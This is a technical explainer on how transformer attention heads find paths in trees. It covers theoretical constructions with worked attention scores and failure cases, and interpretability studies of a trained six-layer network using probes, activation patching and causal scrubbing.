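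Four entries are enough for any number of nodes if the network can compute precisely. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal represent a number $v$ by

$$\phi(v) = \frac{(v,\, 1,\, -v,\, -1)}{\sqrt{2v^2+2}}$$

and show that the dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the numbers are equal. The gap is tiny, however. For whole numbers up to $T$, *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives a guaranteed minimum of $1/(4(T^2+1)^2)$, which is one ten-thousandth for seven nodes. Relying on that guarantee, the head would need $\alpha = 50{,}000$ to concentrate its attention as well as one-hot vectors do at $\alpha = 5$.

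Compact vectors also make feeding blends back in riskier. An even blend of $\phi(1)$ and $\phi(3)$ has a larger dot product with $\phi(2)$ than with either $\phi(1)$ or $\phi(3)$, so a network that weighted nodes 1 and 3 equally would continue from node 2. With independent vectors and Yang and colleagues' matrix $B$, a blend of nodes 1 and 3 matches only those two nodes.

### After the root

Theorem 1 covers exactly as many steps as the path has edges, and that number comes from outside the network. The single head has no output that means "stop". If it keeps running on the example tree, the formula determines what it does.

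After two steps the current node is 1. No edge has node 1 as its child, but the root column has it in the lower slot, so that column gets the score $\alpha$. The third output is a copy of the root column, with node 1 below and nothing above. The query for the fourth step is therefore zero, and so is every score. Softmax gives all eleven columns the same weight, and the output is their plain average. Its upper slot contains

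$$\tfrac{3}{11}a_1 + \tfrac{3}{11}a_2 + \tfrac{2}{11}a_3 + \tfrac{1}{11}a_5$$

which is not a node at all. *The Transformer Cookbook* uses the same effect deliberately, setting queries and keys to zero when a head is supposed to compute an average.

A separate program could use the empty upper slot in the third output as a stop signal. The root column has no other function in this task, since it never matches during the climb and the head would find the same path without it. The construction of Zhu and colleagues also takes the number of steps from outside, but extra steps do no harm there because its vector keeps every node it has reached.

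### Two parents, repeated names and missing edges

The proof requires the current node to appear exactly once among the lower slots. This is always true in a tree with distinct nodes, but the head cannot check it and produces an output for any input.

Suppose the list also contains the edge (3,5), so that node 5 has two parents. Both edges into node 5 score $\alpha$ in the first step, and each gets almost half the weight however large $\alpha$ is. The upper slot of the output is therefore about $\tfrac{1}{2}a_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_3$. In the second step, the edges (1,2) and (1,3) each score $\alpha/2$. At $\alpha = 10$ they get about 97% of the weight between them, so the upper slot is close to $a_1$. The head has reached the root, but its outputs don't match either path, 5 → 2 → 1 or 5 → 3 → 1.

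The two routes meet again only because they have the same length. If the extra edge is (1,5) instead, the first output is half node 2 and half node 1. The edge (1,2) then ties with the root column, and the second output contains only half of node 1, in its upper slot, because one half of the blend has reached the root and the other has already gone past it.

A repeated name has the same effect. If leaf 6 is also called 5, its edge becomes (3,5), and the head can't distinguish two nodes called 5 from one node with two parents. Yang and colleagues rule this out by drawing the names in each tree without repetition. Some repetition is harmless, though. Two leaves called 6 don't affect a climb from node 5, except through the small weights that wrong columns always get. Listing the edge (2,5) twice doesn't matter either, because averaging the two copies gives the same edge. The climb can handle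 several matching columns as long as they all give the same parent.

A missing edge causes a failure that is harder to notice. Without (2,5), nothing matches the goal, and the first output is the average of the seven remaining columns. Nodes 1 and 3 have the largest shares of its upper slot, two sevenths each, because each is the parent in two of the remaining edges. The root column and the edge (1,3) therefore score highest in the second step. At $\alpha = 10$, the upper slot of the second output contains 0.49 of node 1 and 0.06 of node 3, the next largest. The strongest node after two steps is the root, as in a successful climb, so a test that checked only the last node would count the answer as correct even though the input no longer contains any path to node 5.

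## Turning round at the root: two heads and a stage marker

The single climbing head can't do the second half of the forward reasoning task, which is to write the path again in reverse. Theorem 2 of Yang and colleagues gives weights for a one-layer, two-head network that completes the whole task. Head 1 finds the next edge, and head 2 outputs a stage marker, which records whether the network is climbing to the root or returning to the goal.

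### The new input

Each column now has three parts: an upper slot, a lower slot and a marker. The marker is $s_b$ (backward) for climbing or $s_f$ (forward) for returning. For the example tree with goal 5, the input is

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} a_3 & a_1 & a_2 & a_1 & a_3 & a_2 & a_0 & a_0 \\ a_7 & a_2 & a_5 & a_3 & a_6 & a_4 & a_1 & a_5 \\ s_f & s_f & s_f & s_f & s_f & s_f & s_f & s_b \end{pmatrix}$$

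The goal has moved to the lower slot of its column, because both heads take the current node from the lower slot of the last column. The vector $a_0$ fills the empty slots. In the climbing construction this filler was zero, but here it must be linearly independent of the node vectors. A zero vector adds nothing to any score, so the heads couldn't use it to recognize the root and goal columns.

The correct output has $2m$ columns for a path with $m$ edges. In the example, these are $(5,2,s_b)$ and $(2,1,s_b)$ on the way up, then $(1,2,s_f)$ and $(2,5,s_f)$ on the way back. Their lower slots give the nodes in the order the network reaches them: 2, 1, 2, 5.

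### One look-up for both directions

Head 1 does the same thing going up and coming back. It finds a column that has the current node in its lower slot and outputs that column with the two slots swapped. At node 5, for example, it finds the edge (2,5) and outputs (5,2). The parent is now in the lower slot, so it becomes the current node for the next step.

If the head applies this look-up to a column the network has written itself, it goes down instead. The written step (5,2) has node 2 in its lower slot, so a look-up for node 2 that finds this column outputs (2,5), which leads back to the goal. The network therefore builds a list of edges that lead down the path as it climbs.

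The trouble is that the original edges are still in the input. When the network comes back to node 2, three columns have 2 in their lower slot: the original edge (1,2), the written step (5,2) and the latest output, which is (1,2) again. If all three had the same score, the head would average them. After the exchange of slots, two of them lead to node 1 and one leads to node 5, so the lower slot of the output would be

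$$\tfrac{2}{3}a_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}a_5$$

and the network would mostly go back up to the root. Only the marker separates these columns. The written step (5,2) carries $s_b$, and the other two carry $s_f$.

The climb has a milder form of the same problem. At node 2 on the way up, both the edge (1,2) and the network's own last output (5,2) match, and a tie would send half of the answer back to node 5. Head 1 resolves both cases by raising the score of columns whose marker differs from the current one. This favors the original edges while the current marker is $s_b$, and the steps written during the climb once it is $s_f$. The original edges therefore carry $s_f$, even though the network uses them for climbing.

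### The scores

Write $x_j$, $y_j$ and $z_j$ for the upper slot, lower slot and marker of column $j$, and $y$ and $z$ for the lower slot and marker of the last column. Each head adds up three terms:

$$\mu_j = x_j^\top B_1 y + y_j^\top B_2 y + z_j^\top B_3 z$$

$$\nu_j = x_j^\top C_1 y + y_j^\top C_2 y + z_j^\top C_3 z$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the score in head 1 and $\nu_j$ is the score in head 2. The six matrices constructed in Theorem 2 give the terms the values below, which are multiples of a large number $\alpha_1$ in head 1 and of a large number $\alpha_2$ in head 2.

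| Property of the column | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filler in the upper slot | $-a$ | $+1$ |
| Current node in the lower slot | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Marker $s_f$, current marker $s_b$ | $+b_2$ | $-c_2$ |
| Marker $s_b$, current marker $s_b$ | $-b_2$ | $+c_2$ |
| Marker $s_f$, current marker $s_f$ | $-b_1$ | $+c_1$ |
| Marker $s_b$, current marker $s_f$ | $+b_1$ | $-c_1$ |

The marker terms have opposite signs in the two heads. Head 2 gives higher scores to columns with the current marker, so it normally outputs the same marker again. It also adds 1 for filler, which head 1 penalizes. A column with both filler and the current node therefore scores about 2 in head 2. This can happen only in the root column, when the current node is the root, and in the goal column, when the current node is the goal.

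The theorem requires

$$0 < a \leq 1, \quad b_1 > 0, \quad 0 < b_2 < \tfrac{a}{2}, \quad c_1 > 0, \quad 0 < c_2 < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For any tree with distinct nodes, the outputs then approach the correct $2m$ columns as $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ go to infinity. With one-hot vectors for seven nodes and the filler, the six matrices have 264 entries, all determined by the seven numbers $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, a, b_1, b_2, c_1$ and $c_2$.

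### Four steps on the example tree

Take $a = 1$ and $b_1 = b_2 = c_1 = c_2 = \tfrac14$. Head 1 then produces these scores, in units of $\alpha_1$, with the highest in bold:

| Column | Step 1: node 5, $s_b$ | Step 2: node 2, $s_b$ | Step 3: node 1, $s_b$ | Step 4: node 2, $s_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge $(1,2,s_f)$ | 0.25 | **1.25** | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Edge $(2,5,s_f)$ | **1.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
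| Each of the other four edges | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Root (filler, 1, $s_f$) | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Goal (filler, 5, $s_b$) | −0.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Output 1: $(5,2,s_b)$ | | 0.75 | −0.25 | **1.25** |
| Output 2: $(2,1,s_b)$ | | | **0.75** | 0.25 |
| Output 3: $(1,2,s_f)$ | | | | 0.75 |
| Slots of the new output | (5,2) | (2,1) | (1,2) | (2,5) |

The scores of head 2, in units of $\alpha_2$, are as follows.

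| Column | Step 1: node 5, $s_b$ | Step 2: node 2, $s_b$ | Step 3: node 1, $s_b$ | Step 4: node 2, $s_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge $(1,2,s_f)$ | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | **1.25** |
| Edge $(2,5,s_f)$ | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each of the other four edges | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Root (filler, 1, $s_f$) | 0.75 | 0.75 | **1.75** | **1.25** |
| Goal (filler, 5, $s_b$) | **2.25** | **1.25** | 1.25 | 0.75 |
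| Output 1: $(5,2,s_b)$ | | **1.25** | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Output 2: $(2,1,s_b)$ | | | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Output 3: $(1,2,s_f)$ | | | | **1.25** |
| New marker | $s_b$ | $s_b$ | $s_f$ | $s_f$ |

In steps 1 and 2, head 1 climbs as the single-head network does. Head 2 keeps the marker at $s_b$. It has a tie between two columns in step 2, but both carry $s_b$, so their average is also $s_b$. The three-column tie in step 4 is harmless for the same reason.

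The path turns round at step 3. No original edge has node 1 as its child, so head 1's best match is the network's own last output, (2,1), which scores 0.75, against 0.25 for the root column and the edges. Head 1 swaps the slots and outputs (1,2), taking the first step down while the current marker is still $s_b$. In the same step, head 2 gives the root column a score of 1.75, against 1.25 for the goal column and the last output, so the new marker is $s_f$.

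The new marker first has an effect in step 4, where head 1 chooses among the three columns with node 2 in the lower slot. The written step (5,2) now scores 1.25, and the two copies of (1,2) score 0.75. The output is $(2,5,s_f)$, and the network is back at the goal.

### Why $b_2$ and $c_2$ have upper limits

The turning point also determines the limits on $b_2$ and $c_2$. At the root, the last output scores $1 - b_2$ in head 1 and the root column scores $1 - a + b_2$. The last output wins only if

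$$1 - b_2 > 1 - a + b_2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b_2 < \tfrac{a}{2}$$

The values $a = 0.5$ and $b_2 = 0.3$ break this condition. The climb still works, but at the root, the root column scores 0.8 and the last output only 0.7. Head 1 outputs node 1 in the upper slot and filler in the lower one, so the next step has no current node and the network loses the path.

The original edges score $b_2$ at the root, so $b_2$ must also be below $\tfrac12$. The theorem needs no separate condition for this because it limits $a$ to at most 1. At $a = 1$ and $b_2 = 0.6$, the six edges and the root column all score 0.6 while the last output scores 0.4, so head 1 returns a blend of seven columns. A value of $a$ above 1 would cause no problem as long as $b_2$ stayed below $\tfrac12$.

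In head 2, the root column scores $2 - c_2$ at the turning point, while the goal column and the last output score $1 + c_2$. The marker changes only if

$$2 - c_2 > 1 + c_2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c_2 < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At $c_2 = 0.6$, the root column scores 1.4 and the other two score 1.6, so the marker stays at $s_b$. Head 1 still outputs (1,2) because it doesn't depend on head 2 in this step. In the next step, however, the marker $s_b$ directs head 1 to the original edge (1,2), and the network goes back to the root. It then alternates between nodes 1 and 2 and never returns to node 5.

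Both numbers also have to be above zero. In head 1, the right column leads by $2b_2$ after the first step of the climb and by $a - 2b_2$ at the turning point, so raising $b_2$ widens the first lead but narrows the second. The smaller of the two leads is greatest at $b_2 = a/4$, where both are $a/2$. Raising $a$ helps until it reaches 1, after which the edges limit the lead instead. In head 2, the leads are $2c_2$ and $1 - 2c_2$, and the same calculation gives $c_2 = \tfrac14$. The example's values of $a$, $b_2$ and $c_2$ therefore leave the most room for error, and Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent ends up close to them.

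Even so, the leads are only half as large as in the single-head climb. At $\alpha_1 = 10$ with exact earlier outputs, head 1 gives the right column 0.9998 of the weight in step 1, then 0.993, 0.955 and 0.987 in steps 2 to 4. The weight is lowest at the turning point because seven columns tie for the second-highest score. Giving the right column 99% of the weight there requires an $\alpha_1$ of about 13, twice what the single-head climb needs with seven wrong columns.

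### Whether the second head is necessary

One head can do the forward reasoning task. Yang and colleagues write that it takes two, but they prove only that two are enough (Theorem 2). In the four steps of the example, head 1 attends to columns with the markers $s_f$, $s_f$, $s_b$ and $s_b$, and the correct new markers are $s_b$, $s_b$, $s_f$ and $s_f$. The new marker is always the opposite of the one on the column that head 1 selects.

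This holds for every tree the theorem covers. During the climb, head 1 selects original edges, which carry $s_f$, but the output must carry $s_b$. From the turning point on, it selects steps written during the climb, which carry $s_b$, but the output must carry $s_f$. Head 1's value matrix already swaps the two slots. If it also swapped the two markers, which a matrix can do because $s_f$ and $s_b$ are linearly independent, head 1 would produce the complete output by itself.

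The theorem doesn't use this option because it fixes the value matrices in advance, and head 1's matrix discards the marker. So one head finds edges and the other controls the stage because of how Yang and colleagues set up the network, not because the task requires it.

Dutta and colleagues also use two heads in their construction for depth-first search, but divide the work by direction. One head finds an unvisited child and the other retrieves the parent. An earlier layer checks whether the current node has any unvisited children, and the result determines which head acts. They suggest that a single head can hardly distinguish going down an edge from coming back up it. When their input is a string of "up" and "down" steps, one head is enough to compute the Strahler number. The stage marker in the path-finding task similarly labels each written step with its direction.

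### A fifth step

The theorem covers exactly $2m$ steps, a number set from outside the network, as in the single-head climb. Yang and colleagues emphasize that the network determines by itself when to switch from climbing to returning, which it does by detecting the root. The construction has no mechanism for detecting that the return is complete.

If the example network runs for a fifth step, the current node is 5 and the marker is $s_f$. In head 1, the original edge and the fourth output are both (2,5), and both score 0.75, while the next highest score is 0.25. After the exchange, both top-scoring columns become (5,2). In head 2, the goal column contains both filler and the current node and scores 1.75, while the best columns with $s_f$ score 1.25. The new marker is therefore $s_b$, and the fifth output is $(5,2,s_b)$, the same as the first.

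The network's next three outputs repeat outputs 2 to 4, and in the limit of large scores the cycle never ends. This happens because head 2 treats both ends of the path the same way. Arriving at the root gives the marker on the root column, $s_f$, and arriving at the goal gives the marker on the goal column, $s_b$.

With finite scores, the cycle would eventually break down. Each round adds another copy of $(2,1,s_b)$ to the input, and at the turning point all these copies take attention weight from the single root column. At $\alpha_2 = 10$, the root column has about 148 times the weight of one copy, so even with exact outputs, the combined weight of the copies and the goal column would match the root column's after nearly 150 rounds.

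Other permitted values give a different fifth step. The theorem sets no upper limit on $b_1$ and $c_1$, which have no effect until the network is on its way back. For $a$ slightly below 1, there are four cases:

| | $c_1 < \tfrac12$ | $c_1 > \tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1 < a/2$ | $(5,2,s_b)$ | $(5,2,s_f)$ |
| $b_1 > a/2$ | (5, filler, $s_b$) | (5, filler, $s_f$) |

With $(5,2,s_f)$, the network goes back to node 2 but doesn't resume the climb. The marker $s_f$ directs it to the written step (5,2) again, and it moves back and forth between nodes 2 and 5. In the bottom row, the goal column has the highest score in head 1, so the output has filler where the next node should be. A separate program could treat this as a stop signal.

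All four versions produce the same correct output for the first four steps, so a test that ends there couldn't distinguish them. For a network trained by gradient descent, Yang and colleagues prove lower bounds for $b_1$ and $c_1$ but no upper bounds, so their proof doesn't show which case applies to a trained network.

A program could also stop the network in every case by checking for an output with the goal in the lower slot and the marker $s_f$, which first appears in step $2m$. The network could produce its own stop signal if one added a column that pairs the goal with a third marker, and set the scores so that head 2 selects this column only when the current node is the goal and the current marker is $s_f$. The third marker would then appear in the fifth output.

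Dutta and colleagues also fix the number of steps in advance. Their search of a tree with $n$ nodes goes down and up every edge once, which takes $2(n-1)$ steps, or 12 for the example tree. Depth-first search naturally ends when it backs up from the starting node, but they define a successful run for a given number of steps.

### What "forward" means here

The scores confirm that the network does not choose between children on the return. At node 1 it outputs (1,2) because the last step it wrote was (2,1). The edge to the other child, (1,3), scores only 0.25 in that step, the same as edges unrelated to node 1.

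Once the climb is over, the direction of the return depends on the written steps and not on the goal column. Suppose we replace the first two outputs with $(7,3,s_b)$ and $(3,1,s_b)$, a correct climb from node 7, and leave the goal column at 5. At the root, head 1 reverses (3,1) and outputs (1,3). In the next step, the written step (7,3) scores 1.25 and the output is (3,7). The network ends at node 7, although the goal column still contains 5.

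Without any written steps, the network can't go down at all. Suppose that the root column comes last in the input, so that the current node is 1 and the marker is $s_f$. With the example's values, the six edges and the root column all score −0.25 in head 1, and the goal column scores −0.75. For large $\alpha_1$, the lower slot of the output is

$$\tfrac{2}{7}a_1 + \tfrac{2}{7}a_2 + \tfrac{2}{7}a_3 + \tfrac{1}{7}a_0$$

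and it would be the same for any other leaf as the goal. The edges (1,2) and (1,3) don't stand out, because head 1 checks the upper slot only for filler and never compares it with the current node.

To reverse the path, the network follows a chain of links, just as on the way up, except that each node in the new chain has only one child. It doesn't read the written steps from right to left. The columns have no position encodings, and head 1 finds each step by its node and marker, so shuffling all the columns except the last before any step would not change the output.

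Half of the $2m$ outputs are steps in the climb to the root. The six-layer network of Brinkmann and colleagues doesn't write these steps out, because it computes the climb inside its layers.

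## A trained network that climbs the tree inside a single pass

Yang and colleagues took their task from an experiment that Brinkmann and colleagues published eighteen months earlier, in February 2024. The transformer in that experiment climbs the tree inside its layers and outputs only the path from the root to the goal.

Each tree in the experiment has 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The input lists the 15 edges, the goal and the root, and the network has to output the remaining nodes on the path.

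The network has six layers with one attention head each, vectors with 128 entries and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it got 99.7% of the paths completely right on 15,000 new trees. Memorization can't explain this because there are too many possible trees. The paper's formula gives about $2 \times 10^{20}$. A stricter count, which ignores the order of a node's children and allows each node at most two, gives about $3 \times 10^{17}$, which is still two trillion times the size of the training set.

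Two of the researchers had already seen part of the mechanism. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, a hackathon report, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) described attention heads that step back from the goal one edge at a time in a similar six-layer network, but they could not explain what the network's last two layers did.

### Joining the edges and copying the goal

For the example tree, the input would look like this, with spaces between the tokens:

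```
3 →7 , 1 →2 , 2 →5 , 1 →3 , 3 →6 , 2 →4 | 5 : 1
```

The goal follows the vertical bar and the root comes last, so the network produces its first output at the root's position. The real network processed only trees with 16 nodes, so the traces below illustrate the mechanism and are not actual runs.

At each target, the head in the first layer copies the source from the previous position, so the vector at "→5" now also contains node 2. At the last position, it copies the goal, so the vector there contains both nodes 1 and 5.

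Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors to predict something specific, such as which edge a position belongs to. Training a probe doesn't change the network. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain that information in a form that weighted sums can extract. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of the correct answers it finds. A perfect probe scores 1.

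| What the probe predicts | Position | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge | Source | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The edge | Target | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The goal | Nodes on the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The complete edge appears only at the target position, and only after the first layer. The source position can't hold the edge because the mask prevents it from attending to the target, which comes later in the sequence.

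The score of 1.00 means both nodes are present at the target, but not that the network has a special code for each edge. If the vector at "→5" is just the sum of one vector for source 2 and another for target 5, a probe can still identify the edge by adding up the evidence for each. The first layer's weights show how the source gets there. Brinkmann and colleagues computed the head's attention scores from the position encodings alone. Each target position scores highest with the source position just before it, and every position after the goal scores highest with the goal.

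A successful probe also doesn't show that a network uses the information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the network's vectors, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on harder versions of the task, but removing the directions that the probes relied on did not lower accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention to the matching open bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one. Further tests suggested that the depth information may still help the network direct its attention.

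To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its vectors and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy the vector at a chosen position and layer from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with two inputs that had the same tree but different goals. Replacing the vector at the goal's position changed the output a lot before the first layer but little after it, because the network had by then copied the goal to the positions that used it.

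### One level per layer

From the second layer on, the heads climb the tree, and Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads. A deduction head finds the edge whose child is the current node and copies its parent, the same look-up as in the one-layer climb with written steps. The name alludes to induction heads, which other researchers had found in language models. An induction head continues the sequence A B … A with B, while a deduction head continues A B … B with A.

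On the example tree, each layer after the first looks up the node that the layer before it added.

| Layer | Last position attends to | Node added there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal, 5 | 5 |
| 2 | "→5", which also contains 2 | 2 |
| 3 | "→2", which also contains 1 | 1 |

The climb ends at node 1, where the path starts, so the remaining three layers aren't needed for it. The correct output is node 2, the node found just before node 1.

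The network then appends "→2" to the input and runs again. The new last position also copies the goal and climbs from there, but it already finds its own node, 2, in the second layer, so the next output is 5. The network starts again from the goal for every node it writes, whereas the two-head construction reverses a stored path. Each climb is one edge shorter than the last, so a path with five edges takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 look-ups but only five written nodes, compared with ten written steps in the forward reasoning task.

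It is less clear how the network detects that a climb is finished. In the 2023 network, the positions on the path switch from attending to edges to attending to themselves. The position nearest the goal switches first, and each one further up switches a layer later. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that the MLPs control this switch but did not test it.

The first layer does the copying, so a network with $L$ layers can climb at most $L - 1$ edges this way, or five edges with six layers.

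### Testing the climb

Activation patching can show that a vector affects the network's output. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what the vector represents. Researchers replace the vector with one from another input, chosen so that both should represent the same thing under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

The hypothesis is that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal, so on the example tree the head in layer 2 should write node 2. To test this, one could run the network on a different tree in which the goal is 7 and its parent is 2, then copy the layer 2 head's output into the run on the example tree. If that output represents only "node 2", the network will still choose node 2 at the root, even if the trees differ in other ways.

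Brinkmann and colleagues measured how much of the network's performance survives such a replacement:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $L$ is a loss, which is low when the network gives the correct node a high probability. $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacement, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a network that gives every token the same probability. $R$ is 100% if the replacement doesn't change the loss, and 0% if it leaves the network no better than random guessing.

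For paths of up to five edges, $R$ was close to 100%. This is the study's best evidence for backward chaining, since it tests the content of each head's output and not just its importance. But a head whose output has no effect on the prediction would also pass, so results on very short paths provide little evidence about the upper layers. A replacement that helped on some trees and hurt on others could also leave the average loss unchanged.

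On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still fit the hypothesis, but those in layers 5 and 6 do not. For these, Brinkmann and colleagues found values of $R$ well below zero. Random guessing among the network's 35 tokens would give the correct one a probability of 1 in 35. At an $R$ of −100%, the correct token's typical probability would be about 1 in 1,200. The replacement makes the network assign high probability to wrong nodes, so on long paths these two heads must do something other than climb one edge.

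### Partial paths at register tokens

A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges, but the network can climb only five at the last position. For longer paths, it also climbs at other positions in parallel and combines the results in the last layers. Brinkmann and colleagues call these other positions register tokens. Some hold commas, and others hold source nodes that the first layer has already copied to their targets, so the network is free to reuse those positions.

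Each register token starts from its own node, called a subgoal. Register tokens in the edge list can't start from the real goal, because it comes later in the input. The subgoal depends mostly on the token's position. Across 1,000 trees, for instance, the token at position 36 usually started from node 6. It started elsewhere if node 6 had not yet appeared in the input or was a leaf, since leaves never appear as sources. The network therefore prepares partial paths before it has any information about the goal, and some of them will be useless.

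One of the trees in the paper has this path from root to goal:

12 → 10 → 0 → 8 → 1 → 5 → 11 → 7 → 4 → 13 → 15

The root also has another child, node 14. By the end of layer 4, the last position has climbed three edges from the goal and holds nodes 15, 13, 4 and 7. A register token that started from node 7 would by then hold 7, 11, 5 and 1, and one that started from node 1 would hold 1, 8, 0 and 10. These three partial paths join at nodes 7 and 1 to form a path from the goal up to node 10, the correct first step. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the network merges paths this way by copying partial paths from the register tokens to the last position.

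Another probe was trained to read the partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4, and its F1 score was 92.82%. The correct answers for this probe came from the attention patterns. Each head attends almost entirely to one position, so its pattern shows which nodes it collected. The probe therefore confirms that the register tokens contain the nodes that attention led to, but it can't show that later layers use them.

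Activation patching provides that evidence. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at the register tokens after layer 4 with those from another tree and measured the effect on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. They measured this at nodes with more than one child, where more than one next step was possible. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges and a significant one beyond that. The effect appears at the distance where the climb at the last position reaches its limit.

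So the network needs its register tokens on long paths. Which information it uses from them is less certain, because the replacement changes everything at those positions, including any information besides the partial path. The experiment also doesn't show how the last layers find the overlapping pieces.

### Looking one step ahead

The register tokens don't account for every prediction on long paths. The heads in the last two layers also follow a simple rule that favors non-leaf children of the current node. They attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each of these edges lowers the logit of its child and raises the logit of its parent. Each node already on the path also lowers its own logit.

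Suppose every change has size 1. At the root of the example tree, the heads attend to the edges (2,4), (2,5), (3,6) and (3,7). Nodes 4 to 7 each lose 1, while nodes 2 and 3 each gain 2. The rule narrows the next step to nodes 2 and 3 but doesn't determine which is correct. If node 3 were a leaf, it would stay at 0 and the network would correctly choose node 2.

The rule is most useful on long paths, because they leave few nodes for side branches. A path with 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, so the network has at most two places to take a wrong turn, often to a leaf. At the last step, the rule would favor a sibling with children over the goal, since the goal is a leaf. But the goal is then only one edge away, and the network identifies it by climbing.

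Brinkmann and colleagues again used probes to show when the information appears. They trained some probes to identify the current node's children and others to identify which of those children are leaves.

| F1 score | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the current node | 0.00% | 47.88% | 98.20% |
| Which of them are leaves | 0.00% | 49.71% | 95.76% |

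They then repeated the scrubbing test, but left unchanged whatever the last two heads take from the register tokens and from the targets of the edges. This preserved most of the performance on paths of every length. However, path merging and the one-step lookahead depend on exactly the parts that were left unchanged. The test therefore shows that little else in these heads matters, but it doesn't check whether the two mechanisms work as described.

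In a related criticism in the course notes *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), Prakash says the results would have been more convincing with a causal test of the complete mechanism as well as its separate parts. Such a test would also have to replace the outputs of the merging and the lookahead, each with one that should mean the same thing.

### A second network

All these results come from a single trained network. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in training can produce quite different algorithms, so another network might solve the task differently.

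Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a network of the same size, starting from the published code and data. The network reached 99.9% accuracy in about 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and they report that it confirms the original findings. They present no new scrubbing or patching results for it, so their work supports the general account more than the details.

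They also found three problems with the original setup. The first is that the paper describes accuracy as the share of complete paths that are right, but the published code counted individual tokens. If errors were independent, getting 99.7% of tokens right would mean getting about 98.5% of paths right when there are five nodes to write. The new network got 99.9% of complete paths right, so the stricter measure makes little difference in practice.

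The separate tokens for parents and children, which Brinkmann and colleagues had listed among their study's limitations, turned out to be unnecessary. Maltoni and Ferrara used the same token for a node in both roles, and their network learned to distinguish the roles by position.

The third problem is a bias in the trees. The published program first builds the path from the root to the goal out of randomly chosen nodes, then attaches the remaining nodes in ascending numerical order. A node off this path therefore always has a lower number than its children. Any edge from a higher number to a lower one must start on the path, so a network could use the numbers to identify some of the path's nodes without following any edges.

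Maltoni and Ferrara found that such clues can make a large difference on a related task. They removed one edge from each tree and trained networks to output only whether the goal was still reachable. Accuracy was 80% to 90% with the biased trees but fell to 50% to 60%, close to guessing, without the bias.

Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the bias doesn't invalidate the account of backward chaining. The worked example in the original paper gives this some support. It includes the edge 14 → 4 away from the main path, which the biased program could not have produced, so at least some of the trees must have come from another source. But it is unclear whether Maltoni and Ferrara trained on biased trees themselves. They write that they removed the bias before their experiments, but also that they trained on the first 150,000 trees in the published file, which contain it.

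Other experiments in the paper show how much the task depends on depth. A two-layer network without MLPs can't climb far before its first output, and after 50 epochs it got only 54% of root-to-goal paths right. When it wrote the path from the goal to the root instead, it reached 99.7% accuracy after two epochs.

The order in which the six-layer network learned also fits the account. Early in training, when given the correct earlier nodes, it was much more accurate on nodes near the goal, which need only a short climb. After the second epoch, it had the most trouble with paths of intermediate length. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that the longest paths were easier because their trees involve fewer choices between children, which is also why the one-step lookahead works well on those trees.

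Path merging is still the least understood part of the mechanism. Maltoni and Ferrara do not explain it either, but they note that if each layer could double the distance covered, paths of 15 edges would in principle need only four layers.

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) provides related evidence from other graph tasks, using a different method of analysis. On path tasks, the transformers gathered many of the relevant edges in the first two layers when the graph had few edges, but relied more on the third layer when it had many. This is compatible with a first stage that joins up edges, but it is weaker evidence for backward chaining, because a network could collect a path's edges without following them from the goal.

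### What the order of the edges may hide

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network on shuffled edge lists but analyzed it only on lists in backward order, from the edges at the leaves to those at the root. They may therefore have missed part of what the network does.

In their 2023 network, Sheshadri and colleagues found a second kind of climb, which happens at the positions of the edges. If the edge (1,2) comes before (2,5) in the example list, the position of "→5" can attend to "→2" and collect node 1. It then holds nodes 2 and 1, the next two on the way up, so a deduction head that finds "→5" could climb two edges at once. In backward order, (1,2) comes after (2,5), so the mask prevents "→5" from attending to "→2".

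The 2023 network still found the right paths when the edges were in backward order, so it did not depend on this second climb. But in shuffled lists, some edges come after their parent's edge and others before it, so a network could use the second climb wherever the order allows. Brinkmann and colleagues report from preliminary observations that their network works similarly with other orders, apart from minor variations such as different register tokens.

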